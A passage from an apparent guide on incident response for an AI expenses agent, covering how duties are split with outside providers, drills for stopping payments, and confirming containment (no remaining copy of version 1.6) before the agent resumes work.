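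Responsibility may extend beyond the company. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, has a separate part on the duties of AI providers and their customers. The expenses team should settle how these duties are divided in advance. If an outside firm runs the payment server, the contract should specify who can stop the server at night, how soon the firm must hand over its logs, and who tells the affected employees.

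NIST recommends drills for such incidents. A useful drill for the expenses agent would be asking the deputy to stop a test payment late on a Friday, when the usual owner is away. If the deputy lacks the right password, the company will find out before a real incident. After a real incident, NIST's practices call for the organisation to verify and strengthen its containment before the agent resumes work. Here, the company would add a card statement to the test suite and confirm that no copy of version 1.6 remains before switching payments back on.
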